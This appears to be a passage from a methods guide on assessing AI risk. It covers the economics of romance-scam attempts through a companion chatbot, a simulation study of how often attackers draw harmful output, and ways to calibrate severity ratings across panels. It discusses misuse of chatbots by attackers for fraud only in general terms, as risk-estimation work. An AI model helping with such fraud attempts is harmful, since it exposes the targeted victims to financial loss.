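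$5,000 ÷ 1,000 − $2 = $3

If a new filter halves the success rate, the profit falls to 50 cents per attempt and the scams may continue on a large scale. If the filter cuts the success rate to one in 3,000, the criminal loses about 33 cents per attempt and will probably stop or move to another chatbot. A modest improvement in safety could therefore reduce the number of attempts from millions to almost none, and a cheaper way of sending messages could raise it to millions again. Past frequencies are a poor guide to future ones when costs or defences are changing this quickly.

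Simulations can estimate part of this probability. In *HEV Generative Sandbox*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) calculate how often a model will produce harmful content by multiplying three factors: how often a hazardous situation comes up in a domain, how likely a user is to write a prompt that brings out the hazard, and how likely the model is to respond harmfully. They tested about 1,000 questions in each of six domains, including medicine and law, with simulated users ranging from ordinary people to attackers.

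Risk in the legal domain was 2.97 times that for encyclopedic knowledge. Attackers produced 4.3 times as much risk as a baseline user, but that user had every safety filter in place, so the filters may explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues count each response as either harmful or not. A slightly biased answer therefore counts as much as a fatal dosing error, so their figures can't show which domain has the most severe harms.

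The overall risk still depends on what share of users are attackers, which the simulation takes as an input. Suppose 1% of ordinary conversations and 4.3% of attacks produce harmful content. The overall rate is 1.03% if 1% of conversations are attacks, and 1.33% if 10% are. If attackers learn that a chatbot is easy to exploit, their share will rise.

For misuse, it is better to replace the single probability question with two:

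> Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to defraud someone with the companion chatbot during 2027, with the safeguards listed. How many attempts would succeed?

> How many such attempts do you expect during 2027? What would make attackers choose this chatbot over the easiest alternative?

Security specialists can often test whether an attack would work, but estimating whether anyone would attempt it is more speculative. Researchers should therefore publish the two estimates separately rather than multiply them into one figure that looks precise. If hardly anything is known about attackers' intentions, the first estimate may be the only useful one.

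When rating severity, raters should consider victims rather than users in general, because attackers choose whom they target. The typical victim of a romance scam may be lonelier or have more savings than the typical user. Financial losses also need their own column of severity levels, preferably based on the victim's income. A $500 loss is about ten days' income for the delivery driver, but only about one day's income for someone earning $185,000 a year.

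### Making scores comparable

The simplest remedy, as when comparing generators, is to have the same raters score scenarios from both domains in mixed order. However, the raters may not know enough about both domains to do this well. If each domain needs its own panel of specialists, a smaller group who know something about both can also rate scenarios from each, and their ratings can be used to link the two panels' scores.

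Another remedy is to have every rater, whatever their domain, score the same few anchor scenarios. These are separate from the anchors on a rating scale. A good anchor scenario is easy for everyone to understand and leaves few details for raters to fill in themselves. If one panel scores it lower than the other, the panels probably use the scale differently.

In a hypothetical study, 20 chatbot designers rate the severity of chatbot risks, and 20 transplant clinicians rate the severity of kidney-allocation risks. Both panels also rate three anchor scenarios.

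| Scenario | Designers | Clinicians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person sprains an ankle and misses a week of work | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| A person breaks a hip and recovers in six months | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| A person permanently loses the sight of one eye | 4.2 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| **Average of the anchor scenarios** | **3.4** | **2.6** | **0.8** |
| **Average of the panel's own domain** | **3.4** | **3.3** | |

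Relative to the anchor scenarios, the kidney risks are 0.7 points more severe than the chatbot's. The clinicians score the kidney risks 0.7 points above the anchors, while the designers score the chatbot's risks the same as the anchors. The chatbot's raw average is slightly higher because the designers score the anchors higher than the clinicians do.

To calculate the uncertainty, the researcher subtracts each rater's average score for the anchor scenarios from their average score for the domain scenarios. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 in each panel of 20 raters, the standard error of the gap is 0.6 × √(2 ÷ 20), or 0.19, and the 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 1.07. This interval includes uncertainty from the choice of raters but not from the choice of scenarios. Subtracting scores also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, so the final analysis should use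 the ordinal model described earlier.

The method works only if both panels understand the anchor scenarios in the same way. Suppose the study had included a fourth anchor, about a person who spends four hours a day with a chatbot and stops seeing friends. The designers give it 3.5 and the clinicians 3.4. The clinicians usually score 0.8 lower than the designers, so they are treating this scenario as 0.7 more severe than expected. They may have seen what isolation does to patients, or the designers may be accustomed to heavy chatbot use. Including this anchor would reduce the estimated difference in strictness from 0.8 to about 0.63 and understate the severity of the kidney risks.

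Two panels may score an anchor scenario differently even after allowing for their general scoring tendencies, which psychologists who design tests call differential item functioning. A researcher can test for it by adding an interaction between panel and anchor scenario to the ordinal model. With three or four anchor scenarios, it's hard to tell which one is unusual, so six to eight are safer. They should cover the whole scale, because two panels might agree about deaths but not about minor injuries. The researcher should report any unusual anchor scenario, try the adjustment with and without it, and ask raters to explain their scores.

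The same test can reveal when a question changes meaning between domains. If clinicians and designers agree on the severity of the anchor scenarios but not on their probability, they may be answering the probability question with different assumptions about who is exposed.

Where no common standard exists, researchers can rank scenarios within each domain. The chatbot team can then work on its ten highest-ranked risks and the kidney team on its own ten, without deciding whether a score of 4 means the same in both domains. Researchers can also use ranks to compare generators, for example by counting how many of the top ten risks in each domain came from AI-assisted teams. But even a harmless product has ten highest-ranked risks, so researchers can't use ranks to divide a budget between domains. For that they need estimates in common units, such as the expected number of deaths or hospital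 stays per million users each year.
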